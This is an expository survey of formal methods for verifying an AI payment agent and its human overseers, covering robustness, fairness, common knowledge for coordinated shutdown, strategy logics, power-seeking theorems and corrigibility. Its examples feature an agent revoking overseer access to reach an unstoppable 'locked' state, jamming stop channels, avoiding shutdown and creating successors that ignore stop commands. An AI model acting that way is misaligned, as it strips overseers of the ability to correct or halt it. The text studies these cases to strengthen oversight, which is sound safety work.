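Suppose the payment agent uses a neural network to score invoices for fraud. One evaluation of the network counts as a run, consisting of an input and an output. Local robustness means that small changes to one *given* invoice do not change the result. Global robustness covers all pairs of similar invoices:

∀x ∀x′ (‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the largest difference in any input, and N(x) is the network's score. The requirement is a 2-safety hyperproperty. It is first-order because its variables stand for lists of numbers and a run of the network has no further structure.

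Global robustness is too strict for a network that outputs a decision instead of a score. If an accepted invoice is changed into a rejected one in steps smaller than ε, the decision must flip at some step, which violates global robustness. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) therefore requires only that no small change alter a decision the network makes with high confidence. Its method verifies two copies of the network together.

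Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, relax the requirement further, so that two similar inputs may get different decisions unless the network is confident about both. Their tool tracks the difference between the two copies directly. For example, if a neuron's value lies between 0 and 2 in each copy, subtracting the ranges shows only that the difference is at most 2. But if the inputs to the two copies are nearly equal, the actual difference may never exceed 0.01. The previous method had handled up to 15 neurons, and this one handles up to 500. Some of its results, with a limit of two hours, were:

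| Network | ε | Confidence threshold | A confident decision never changes | Two confident decisions never differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | 0.001 | 0.6 | no answer | proved in 6,914 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved in 6,742 s | proved in 6,355 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| Activity recognition, 500 neurons | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | disproved in 11 s |
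| | 0.01 | 0.9 | no answer | proved in 11 s |
| | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved in 2.5 s | proved in 7.2 s |

The pair of inputs that disproves the weaker requirement at a threshold of 0.6 also disproves the stronger one, although the tool ran out of memory when checking the stronger one. A high threshold makes the proof easier partly because the guarantee then covers fewer inputs.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tried a related method on 817 global robustness problems. An existing tool solved 115 of them. Splitting the remaining problems into cases, according to which copy of a neuron has the larger value, solved another 204, leaving 61% of the 817 unsolved. The image problems were global only in a limited sense, because the inputs had to lie within at most 12 of 256 brightness levels of a given image.

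Individual fairness has the same logical form. Suppose the company wants a supplier's country to make no difference to the fraud decision:

∀x ∀x′ (x and x′ differ at most in country → N(x) = N(x′))

A network that ignores the country but uses the invoice's language satisfies this formula, even if the effect on suppliers is much the same. To check the formula, *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) gives two copies of the network inputs that are identical except for the protected attributes, and a solver either proves that the copies always agree or finds a pair of inputs on which they differ. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) uses a similar double network to search for such pairs.

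*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the proportion of inputs for which its tool can certify fairness. A certificate can cover a whole region around an input, including unsampled inputs, but the score doesn't measure fairness outside these regions. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) trains the network so that fairness is guaranteed over the whole input space, which avoids having to repair an unfair network afterwards.

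One pair of runs that violates fairness is enough to disprove it, and testing often finds many. *FairLint-DL* (2026) tested a network that uses US census data to predict whether a person has a high income. For 96% of 500 sampled people, the prediction depended on age, race, sex and country by more than the tool's threshold of 0.1 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. Age was the network's second most important input, so the rate might be much lower if the company allowed the network to use age.

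## Common knowledge and other requirements about sets of runs

A HyperLTL formula compares a fixed number of runs, but some requirements depend on chains of runs that can have any length. The best-known examples concern what several people know about each other's knowledge.

Suppose two overseers in different offices must each turn a key at the same moment to start a backup system once the payment agent has stopped. Neither may turn a key while the agent is running, and neither may turn one alone. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves that they can follow these rules only if they have common knowledge that the agent has stopped, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

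In this theory, an overseer knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation where the overseer would have the same information. The proof assumes that each overseer's decision depends only on the information that overseer has.

1. A turns the key only if the agent has stopped. If A could do so without knowing this, the agent would still be running in some situation that looks the same to A. A would turn the key there too and break the rule. So A must know that the agent has stopped.
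2. B turns the key only when A does, and therefore only if A knows that the agent has stopped. By the reasoning in step 1, B must know that A knows.
3. A turns the key only when B does, so A must know that B knows that A knows. One can repeat this step for ever.

Overseers who act one after another need less than common knowledge. Suppose A cuts off the agent's bank access, then B starts the backup system, and then C informs the suppliers. By another of Moses's theorems, C has to know that B knows that A knows that the agent has stopped, which is one level of knowledge for each person.

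### Why no fixed depth is enough

Suppose A sees the agent stop and sends B a message, but messages can get lost. If the message arrives, B knows that the agent has stopped, but A doesn't know that B knows. If B's reply arrives, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that the reply arrived. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that the overseers can never turn the keys, however many messages arrive. Suppose some procedure let them do it, and take a run in which they do it after the fewest possible delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender would have turned the key even if the message had been lost. The other overseer would then have had to turn the other key too. The overseers would therefore have turned the keys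 with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of run unless no messages arrived. But in that case B has no idea whether the agent has stopped. Computer scientists usually tell this story about two generals who must attack together.

Unreliable messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't be common knowledge without them. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, each person involved must come to know infinitely many new facts when something becomes common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that everyone's information must also change at the same moment.

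At five o'clock, everyone who can see a shared clock has common knowledge that it is five. If the software is certain to stop the agent by five every day, the overseers can agree in advance to turn the keys then. The company could also stop requiring the overseers to act at exactly the same time. If every message arrives within a minute, they can act within a minute of each other, which requires only a weaker kind of knowledge.

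### The formula

*Hyper²LTL*, which *Second-Order Hyperproperties* introduced, adds quantifiers over sets of runs to HyperLTL. Let π′ ∼_A π″ mean that A cannot tell the runs π′ and π″ apart, and similarly for B. In slightly simplified notation, the following formula states that in some run, φ is common knowledge:

∃π ∃X [ π ∈ X ∧ ∀π′ ∈ X ∀π″ ((π′ ∼_A π″ ∨ π′ ∼_B π″) → π″ ∈ X) ∧ ∀π′ ∈ X φ(π′) ]

Its three clauses are:

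- π ∈ X: the set X contains the actual run.
- ∀π′ ∈ X ∀π″ (…): if a run is in X and either overseer can't tell it from another run of the system, that other run is in X too.
- ∀π′ ∈ X φ(π′): φ is true in every run in X.

For the keys, the company would replace "there is a run" with "for every run in which the overseers turn their keys". The formula has the same form as the one about delegation chains, with runs in place of agents.

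The formula compares whole runs, but an overseer who has to decide during a run has seen only its beginning. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* adds a trace variable that marks the current moment, so the formula compares runs only up to that point.

### Two agents and five runs

In the paper's main example, two agents watch a system in which exactly one of the letters a, b, c and d is true at each moment. Agent 1 sees only a and d, and agent 2 sees only c and d. The actual run is n copies of a, followed by d forever. Do the agents have common knowledge that the second letter is a?

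With n = 3, the set X grows as follows. A dot stands for a letter that the agent can't see.

| Round | Run added | Who can't tell it from the previous run | What that agent sees in both | Is the second letter a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a a a d d … | (actual run) | – | yes |
| 2 | a a b d d … | agent 2 | · · · d d … | yes |
| 3 | a a c d d … | agent 1 | a a · d d … | yes |
| 4 | a b c d d … | agent 2 | · · c d d … | no |
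| 5 | a c c d d … | agent 1 | a · · d d … | no |

The claim fails in round 4. Both agents know that the second letter is a, and both know that both know it. But agent 2 doesn't know that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows it, because three links lead from the actual run to one whose second letter is b.

For general n, the chain has 2n − 1 runs, and the first run that violates the claim is 2n − 3 links from the start. With n = 100, "everyone knows that everyone knows …" is therefore true for 196 levels and false at the 197th. For any fixed depth the company chose, a large enough n would satisfy the requirement to that depth without common knowledge.

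All five runs do start with a, so the agents have common knowledge of the first letter.

### Reachability between runs

Halpern and Moses describe knowledge as a graph that links two situations whenever some agent can't tell them apart. A fact is known to depth k if it is true in every situation within k links of the current one, and it is common knowledge if it is true in every situation reachable through any number of links. HyperLTL can't express reachability through arbitrarily many of these links, just as first-order logic can't express delegation chains of arbitrary length.

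The company therefore doesn't have to search through all sets of runs for a suitable X. Any set that satisfies the first two clauses contains every reachable run, so if φ is true throughout such a set, it is also true throughout the smallest one, which is the set of reachable runs. That smallest set is the least fixpoint of the rule "add every run that some agent can't tell from a run already in the set".

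We can also start with all the runs and remove some. In the example, we first remove the last two runs because their second letter isn't a. Then we remove a a c d, because agent 2 can't tell it from a run already removed, and then a a b d and a a a d. The runs that remain are the ones in which the claim is common knowledge, and here there are none. The set of remaining runs is a greatest fixpoint, which is how Halpern and Moses characterise common knowledge.

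### The HySO tool

HySO, the tool that accompanies *Second-Order Hyperproperties*, checks formulas in which rules of this kind define the sets. It represents each set by an automaton and approximates the set from both sides:

1. For a lower bound, it starts with the empty set and applies the rule for a number of rounds. Every run it has added certainly belongs to X.
2. For an upper bound, a learning algorithm proposes an automaton, and the tool checks that the rule adds nothing to the set of runs it accepts. Such a set must contain X. It is an inductive invariant, with runs in place of states.
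3. To prove that φ is true in every run in X, the tool checks the upper bound. To refute this, it looks for a violation in the lower bound. If neither attempt succeeds, it improves the bounds and tries again.

If a round adds nothing new, the lower bound is exact and settles the question. But the rounds can go on forever. Suppose a run contains one payment, and swapping the payment with the idle moment next to it always gives an equivalent run. Each round then adds a run with a later payment. The set of all runs with at most one payment is still an upper bound, since a swap never creates a payment. HySO solved two tests that required learned bounds of this kind, in 1.07 and 2.13 seconds.

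In the two-agent example, it confirmed that the first letter is common knowledge:

| n | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.51 s |
| 3 | 5 | 1.20 s |
| 10 | 19 | 3.81 s |
| 100 | 199 | 102.8 s |

Another test used the muddy children puzzle. Some of n children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees everyone's forehead except their own. The children have common knowledge that at least one of them is muddy. In each round, those who can work out their own state step forward. HySO checked whether m rounds are enough to give the children common knowledge of exactly who is muddy. With four children, it found that three rounds are too few (1.67 seconds) and four are enough (1.19 seconds). All nine reported combinations of n and m took less than three seconds.

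The muddy children formula requires all the runs in X to agree on who is muddy, so it compares the runs in X with each other. LTL extended only with an operator for "it is common knowledge that …" can't express this comparison. A requirement that overseers have common knowledge of *how much* the agent has paid out might need the same kind of comparison.

These systems are tiny, and HySO is not guaranteed to finish on a given problem. No tool could be, because the general problem is undecidable.

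### How hard the checks are

Model checking the full logic is as hard as deciding truth in third-order arithmetic, because a run can be encoded as a set of numbers, and a set of runs as a set of such sets.

Third-order arithmetic can express the continuum hypothesis, the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Therefore, for some finite system and some Hyper²LTL formula, those axioms don't settle whether the system satisfies the formula.

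Frenkel and colleagues prove that the problem is just as hard if the quantifiers range only over the smallest or largest sets that meet some condition, or only over sets of the system's own runs.

Model checking becomes easier when the sets are restricted to least fixpoints. In a March 2026 revision, Frenkel and colleagues prove that it is then exactly as hard as deciding truth in second-order arithmetic, where quantifiers range only over numbers and sets of numbers. Every run in a least fixpoint is added after finitely many applications of the rule, so a finite list of runs justifies its membership. A single set of numbers can encode this list, so sets of sets are no longer necessary.

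Even so, no algorithm can decide truth in second-order arithmetic. One can show that fixpoints over runs are undecidable by letting each run describe one configuration of a Turing machine, with its tape symbols written out moment by moment. The rule can then add the run that describes the next configuration, and "some run in the set describes a halted machine" is true exactly when the machine halts.

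Common knowledge itself is sometimes much easier to check, depending on what the overseers remember and how they communicate. In *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden study LTL with operators for knowledge and common knowledge. If each overseer uses only what is currently visible, with or without a clock, checking takes only polynomial memory. The same is true if the overseers remember everything they have seen but communicate only by synchronous broadcast to everyone. If two or more overseers remember everything and can communicate in other ways, the checking problem is undecidable in general. A company might therefore use a shared status display both to give its overseers common knowledge and to make the design easier to verify.

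The checks also become decidable if the system has no loops, apart from idling at the end of a run. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026), in *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures*, give the cost for a fixed formula as the system grows:

| Sets in the formula | Any finite-state system | System without loops | Runs stored as a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| arbitrary | as hard as third-order arithmetic | exponential memory | polynomial memory |
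| least fixpoints | as hard as second-order arithmetic | exponential time | polynomial time |

A tree with n states has at most n runs. Each round of a fixpoint computation adds at least one run or ends the computation, so there are at most about n rounds. But a system without loops can have exponentially many runs if its branches can merge and split again. For example, a session of 30 yes-or-no decisions can produce about a billion runs from a few dozen states.

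### Monitoring logs

A company that can't model its agent can still check the agent's logs for violations. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) covers two settings. In the first, a fixed number of runs proceed in parallel. With five runs, any set of runs has at most five members, so five ordinary trace quantifiers can replace "there exists a set of runs", and existing HyperLTL monitors are enough.

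In the second setting, completed runs arrive one after another without limit. A monitor can then give a final answer only if no later run could change it, and no algorithm can determine for every formula whether such answers are possible. For common knowledge, the monitor can report a violation as final, because new runs can only enlarge the set X, so a run in X that violates φ stays there. It can never confirm common knowledge, since the next run might violate it.

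In their main example, a sender (agent 1) keeps trying to send a message (s) until the receiver (agent 2) gets it (r), either immediately or after a delay of one step (d). The sender sees only s, and the receiver sees only r. For runs of four steps, one chain is

s r r r ∼₁ s d r r ∼₂ s s r r ∼₁ s s d r ∼₂ s s s r ∼₁ s s s d

In the first run, the receiver has had the message for three steps. In the last run, the message still hasn't arrived when the log ends. The sender and receiver therefore lack common knowledge that the message has arrived, even though the delay is never more than one step. Overseers who report a shutdown over a channel like this would have the same problem.

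Beutner and colleagues' tool, MoSo, found the violation in every test, taking 0.51 seconds for 35 runs of 20 steps and 230.71 seconds for 155 runs of 80 steps. On the muddy children puzzle, MoSo was much faster with fixpoints, handling nine children in 0.4 seconds. When it had to search through arbitrary sets instead, three children took 1.1 seconds and four exceeded the one-minute limit.

### Runs at different speeds

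Sets of runs are also useful for comparing runs whose timing differs. If two runs have the same invoice but one takes two steps longer to load a file, it pays two steps later. Observational determinism then fails, even if nobody outside the company could notice the delay.

An asynchronous version allows the company to slow down either run by repeating some of its states. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* expresses this with two least fixpoints. X₁ contains the first run and every run made by repeating one more state of a run already in X₁. X₂ does the same for the second run. Some member of X₁ must then agree with some member of X₂ at every moment.

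HySO took 0.34 seconds to show that the synchronous version fails on one small program, and 0.86 seconds to show that the asynchronous version holds on it. The asynchronous version is unsuitable if suppliers can learn something from payment dates, because it ignores those dates.

### Causes as sets of events

After a wrongful payment, the company may want to know what caused it. Suppose the agent pays an invoice if at least one overseer approves it, and overseers A and B both approve a fraudulent one. The agent would still have paid if only one of them had withheld approval, but not if both had, so the cause is a set of two events.

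On a simple definition, a set C of inputs to a run π caused the payment if

Avoids(C) ∧ ∀C′ (C′ ⊊ C → ¬Avoids(C′))

Here Avoids(C) means that the agent doesn't make the payment in any run whose inputs differ from those of π exactly in C, and C′ ⊊ C means that C′ is a smaller set contained in C. The second clause excludes irrelevant events, such as a third overseer logging in. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* lists causality among the properties that involve a smallest or largest set of this kind.

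The requirement "overseers' approvals caused every wrongful payment" then contains the quantifier "there exists a set C of approvals". A run with 20 approvals has about a million such sets. If withholding an approval can never trigger a payment, 21 checks are enough. An investigator first checks that withholding all 20 would have prevented the payment, then restores them one at a time, withholding an approval again only if restoring it lets the payment happen. The approvals still withheld at the end are a cause.

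## Requirements about what agents are able to do: strategies, shutdown and power

The company also wants a guarantee that an overseer is still able to stop the payment agent, whatever the agent does. This ability differs from the requirement that the agent always shuts down when told, which is the condition G(stop → F off) on single runs.

A small game shows the difference. At each step, an overseer and the agent choose their actions at the same time. The overseer can wait or give a stop command. While working, the agent can pay invoices or start to revoke the overseer's access.

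| State | If the overseer waits | If the overseer gives a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| working | working if the agent pays, revoking if it starts to revoke access | off |
| revoking | locked | off |
| locked | locked | (impossible) |
| off | off | – |

Requiring an agent to shut down whenever it is told to does not guarantee that an overseer can shut it down, or vice versa. Every stop command might switch an agent off at the next step, yet the agent can reach a state, "locked", where nobody can send it commands. Conversely, an agent might ignore stop commands even though an overseer could cut its power.

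According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Elliott Thornley's version of the problem is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button and that don't try to prevent or cause the pressing. The second condition rules out "locked", but both conditions are about how the agent behaves. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) likewise considers agents that go to a shutdown state even though they could avoid it. A requirement about the overseer's ability covers everything the agent could do, including what it would never choose to do. This makes it harder to meet, but it doesn't depend on the agent's training having worked.

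### Quantifying over strategies

A strategy for the overseer is a function σ that gives an action for every history, meaning every finite sequence of states so far. "The overseer can stop the agent" becomes

∃σ ∀τ ∃i Off(σ, τ, i)

Here τ ranges over the agent's strategies, and Off(σ, τ, i) means that the agent is off at step i of the run that σ and τ produce. Since the agent can keep working for any number of steps, even this four-state game has infinitely many histories and uncountably many strategies.

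If the objects are histories, the formula is second-order because σ amounts to a set of them. The overseer has only two actions, so σ can be described by the histories after which the overseer commands a stop. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) similarly replaces quantifiers over strategies with quantifiers over extra atomic propositions. In *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic*, Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2012) call strategies "first-order objects", but this only means that they count strategies among the objects, as other researchers do with traces.

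The order of the two quantifiers matters. Suppose that at each step the overseer sends a stop command over one of two channels while the agent jams one of them. For every strategy of the agent, some strategy of the overseer succeeds, because it uses the channel that the agent leaves open. But no single strategy of the overseer succeeds against every agent. "The agent cannot prevent shutdown" is therefore true, while "the overseer can guarantee shutdown" is false. (An overseer who chose channels by tossing a coin would get through eventually with probability 1, but the strategies considered here are not random.)

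### ATL on the small game

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), introduced by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, builds the quantifiers over strategies into an operator, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the members of group A have strategies that make ψ true whatever everyone else does. In ATL, each temporal operator must come directly after a strategy operator, while ATL\* allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

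The path quantifiers of branching-time logic are the two extreme cases. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (2017) explains that "on every path" is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, where the group is empty, and "on some path" is the same operator with everybody in the group. EF off is therefore true even if shutdown needs the agent's cooperation, but ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off is then false because the overseer can't force shutdown alone.

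To find the states of the small game where ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off is true, we can work backwards:

1. Start with the set {off}.
2. Add every state in which the overseer has an action that leads into the set whatever the agent does. This adds "working" and "revoking", because a stop command works in both.
3. Repeat. The only move from "locked" leads back to "locked", so nothing is added and the calculation ends.

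The formula is true in "working", where the agent starts. But the company wants to be *still* able to stop the agent later, which can mean two things:

| Formula | Meaning | True in "working"? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off | whatever anyone does, the overseer never loses the ability | no |
| ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off | the overseer can act so as never to lose it | yes |

The upper formula is false because the overseer might wait while the agent revokes access. The lower formula is true because the overseer can watch for "revoking" and give the stop command then. If commands given in "revoking" came too late, the lower formula would still be true, but only because the overseer could switch the agent off at step 0. A company that wants to use the agent should therefore also require that the overseer can keep the ability to switch it off while it works.

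### Naming and sharing strategies

ATL has no names for strategies, so it can't require two people to follow the same one. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced strategy logic, which has variables for strategies, for games in which two players take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, generalised it to any number of players who move at the same time. In their notation, (A, x) means that A follows strategy x. The following formula requires overseers A and B to share a strategy that stops the payment agent p:

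∃x ∀z (A, x)(B, x)(p, z) F off

Suppose the software accepts a stop command only if exactly one overseer gives it. Then ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩F off is true, since the overseers can agree that A will give the command. The formula with the shared strategy is false, because two people who follow the same strategy and see the same history always act alike. The company therefore has to give the two overseers different instructions. Sub-agents that run copies of the same software can have the same problem.

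Strategy logic can also express that a group of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The formula is true when every player who could achieve their goal with a different strategy already achieves it with their current one. The company could use this to require an equilibrium in which the agent leaves the overseer's access alone.

### What checking costs

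The cost of model checking depends on what the players can see and remember. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, list the costs for players who see and remember everything. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, give those for players who see only part of the state and remember nothing:

| Logic | Full information and memory | Partial information, no memory |
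|---|---|---|
| ATL | polynomial time | polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP problems |
| ATL\* | doubly exponential time | polynomial memory |
| Strategy logic | nonelementary | polynomial memory |

Checking an ATL goal takes little computation when the players are fully informed, because they never need to remember earlier states to achieve it. In the small game, only the overseer's choices in "working" and "revoking" matter, which leaves four strategies. The backward calculation finds a successful one without trying them all.

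Strategy logic is hard to check for the same reason as monadic second-order logic: its formulas can switch between "there exists" and "for all". For a fixed formula, however, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the game. Mogavero and colleagues also found a fragment that is no harder to check than ATL\* but can express more. In this fragment, each group of strategy quantifiers applies to a single temporal goal, so one can choose actions history by history, without knowing what the other players would have done after different histories.

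These figures apply when every state is listed, but many model checkers accept descriptions that can be exponentially shorter. With these, checking ATL with full information takes exponential time in the worst case. With partial information and no memory, it takes polynomial time with calls to a solver for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long but are easy to check relative to that length. He and colleagues proved this in October 2026, correcting an earlier result that had put the complexity lower.

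Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli built the first tool for full ATL\*. For runs that end, it uses a backward calculation similar to the one above. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) instead consider only strategies that people could plausibly follow. Such a strategy is a short list of rules, for example "if the agent is revoking access, stop it; otherwise wait", with a limit k on the total size of the conditions. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with k, so a language model proposes one and a model checker tests it.

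This method reached 92% accuracy on a new benchmark and handled games with up to 50 states and groups of 11 agents. The strategy is the witness, so a positive answer is certain once the checker accepts the strategy. If the language model finds no strategy, one may still exist.

### Overseers who cannot see everything

If the overseer can't tell "working" from "revoking", giving a stop command at once still guarantees shutdown. But the company may also want the overseer never to stop an agent that is working properly and never to let it reach "locked". The rule about revoking achieves both when the overseer has full information, but no strategy achieves both when it can't distinguish the two states. The overseer has to wait at step 0, when the agent is certainly working. At step 1, a stop command is wrong if the agent is still working, and waiting is wrong if it is revoking access.

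Partial information also makes the word "can" ambiguous. Suppose one of two codes stops the agent and the other locks the console, but the overseer doesn't know which is which. Under what He and colleagues call the objective semantics, the overseer can stop the agent, because entering the right code works. The subjective semantics requires a single strategy that works in every state the overseer considers possible, and there isn't one here. A company that relies on its overseers needs the subjective semantics.

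If overseers choose their moves based only on what they currently see, they have finitely many strategies in a finite game. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the usual algorithm for ATL, which guesses a strategy, deletes the moves that strategy never makes, and checks the remaining paths with ordinary branching-time logic.

If they also remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case. Computer scientists long cited an unpublished proof of this by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, published a full one, which needs only the formula ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩G ok: two overseers can keep the system out of an error state for ever. For any Turing machine, they construct a game in which this is true exactly when the machine never halts:

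1. A third player makes choices that the overseers can't fully see, so many histories of the same length are possible. Together, these histories represent the machine's tape, with one history for each cell and one for each gap between neighbouring cells.
2. A can't tell the history for a cell from the history for the gap on its right. B can't tell the history for that gap from the history for the next cell.
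3. Each overseer has to choose the same action after histories that look the same. If the machine's head moves right, A's action at the old cell must match A's action at the gap. One step later, B's action at the gap must match B's action at the next cell. This passes the move along to the next cell.
4. Any action that misrepresents the machine leads to the error state. If the machine halts, no correct action is left.

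The proof relies on a chain of histories in which A can't tell the first from the second, B can't tell the second from the third, and so on, like the chains of runs that prevent common knowledge. Memory matters because the tape can grow without limit, so the overseers need to respond differently to more and more histories. Restricting them to computable strategies doesn't help, because simple programs can already compute the strategies in the proof.

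Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove that the problem becomes decidable when observations are hierarchical, meaning that the players can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. Overseers who all watch the same status display meet this condition.

### Comparing the outcomes of strategies

A strategy respects the limits of an overseer's view if it chooses the same action in any two runs that have looked the same so far. This condition compares runs, so it is a hyperproperty. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, introduced a logic (HyperSL) that can express it by quantifying over strategies and comparing the runs they produce. The logic can also express that the overseer has a strategy x that stops the agent at least as soon as any other strategy y would:

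∃x ∀y ∀z (¬off₂ W off₁)

Run 1 results from x and the agent's strategy z, and run 2 from y and z. The bracketed part means the agent is not off in run 2 before it is off in run 1. In the small game, "stop at once" is such a strategy. Ordinary strategy logic can't compare these times across runs, because it evaluates a separate LTL formula on each run and combines only the truth values.

*Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) proves that HyperSL and strategy logic with partial information are equally expressive, provided that no formula about strategies occurs inside a temporal one. The translation from HyperSL applies self-composition to the game and prevents the players in each copy from seeing the other copies. Model checking is undecidable for both logics.

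Some less expressive logics remain decidable. *HyperATL\** (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) extended ATL\* to compare runs, which is enough for many security requirements. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (2023) added shared strategies and a tool, HyMASMC. The tool now handles a decidable fragment of HyperSL that includes both logics.

### Claims about every reward function

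Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, in particular, to avoid shutdown. Here, a reward function is a map from states to numbers, without the memory of a reward machine, so "for most reward functions" quantifies over functions.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown and stay off forever, or go through a waiting state and then choose between two permanent jobs, a and b. If it maximises its long-run average reward, it accepts shutdown only if neither job has a higher reward than being off. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to "off", a and b, and continuing is better in four of them.

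Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. For every reward function, at least as many of the ways of permuting its values among the states must favour continuing as favour shutdown. The proof turns each reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing, by swapping the reward for being off, which is the highest, with that of job a. Different reward functions always give different results, so at least as many favour continuing.

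They also define the agent's power in a state s, for a discount factor γ and a probability distribution over reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over the distribution. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], the agent's power is 1/2 when it is off and 2/3 in the waiting state, where it can choose the better of two jobs.

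In a fixed finite environment, a reward function is just a finite list of numbers. Let w, a, b and o be the rewards of the waiting state, the two jobs and being off. With discount factor γ, continuing is strictly better than shutdown if

(1 − γ)w + γa > o ∨ (1 − γ)w + γb > o

"For every reward function" becomes ∀w ∀a ∀b ∀o, where the variables are real numbers. A finite combination of "and" and "or" can express the count, because four rewards have only 24 permutations. The starting state's reward doesn't affect the choice. The result is a first-order sentence about real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can determine whether each such sentence is true, which is impossible for the natural numbers.

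Such a check can also refute a claim. With γ = 1/2, the rewards −100, 0, 4 and 5 make shutdown better in 14 of their 24 orders, so "most reward functions favour continuing" is false here for an agent that discounts this heavily. The theorem still holds, because it covers average reward in this environment but requires more symmetry when there is discounting. For a fixed γ the inequalities are linear, so linear programming can be used to search for a counterexample, but ten states already have over 3.6 million permutations.

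The reduction needs a separate sentence for each environment, with one variable for each state, so a theorem about environments of every size still needs a general proof. Turner and colleagues' theorems also cover arbitrary probability distributions over reward functions. A distribution over at most five reward functions can be written as five lists of numbers and five probabilities, but an arbitrary one can't be written as a finite list.

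*The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the theorems concern most reward functions, not all. The same claim about all reward functions is false, because an agent rewarded only for being off will accept shutdown.

Even the claim that most permutations of the rewards favour avoiding shutdown depends on how one divides the world into states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows this with an example called Dreamland, which replaces "off" with five harmless permanent states where the agent just counts sheep. If the five states and the two jobs all have different rewards, five-sevenths of the permutations now favour going to sleep. Either the danger has an easy solution, or a sophisticated agent would value all five states alike, in which case counting permutations is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short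 of disempowering humanity.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions at random and usually try to specify good ones. Their theorems are also about optimal policies, and *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the analysis to goals that an agent learns in training, and argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations.

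## Requirements that successor systems must inherit

An overseer's power to stop the payment agent does little good if the agent can hand its work to a new agent that ignores stop commands. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) covers this case in its definition of a corrigible AI system. Such a system tolerates attempts to alter it or switch it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. It may therefore create new agents only if they are also corrigible.

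Soares and colleagues used a weaker condition for a simplified problem about a shutdown button, requiring only that new agents obey shutdown commands. Suppose the payment agent creates agent *a*, which obeys every stop command, and *a* creates agent *b*, which obeys none. The payment agent meets the weaker condition, but it isn't corrigible because it created *a*, and *a* isn't corrigible because it created *b*.

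### A property that occurs in its own definition

Let C(x, y) mean that x creates y, and let Obeys(x) mean that x itself meets all the other conditions. Then corrigibility should satisfy

Corr(x) ↔ Obeys(x) ∧ ∀y (C(x, y) → Corr(y))

This is circular, and more than one set of agents can fit it. Suppose each version of the payment agent creates the next, without end, and all of them obey. "Every version is corrigible" fits the formula. So does "no version is corrigible", because each version then creates an incorrigible one. The intended meaning is the largest set that fits, which is a greatest fixpoint:

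∃X [ X(p) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → (Obeys(y) ∧ ∀z (C(y, z) → X(z)))) ]

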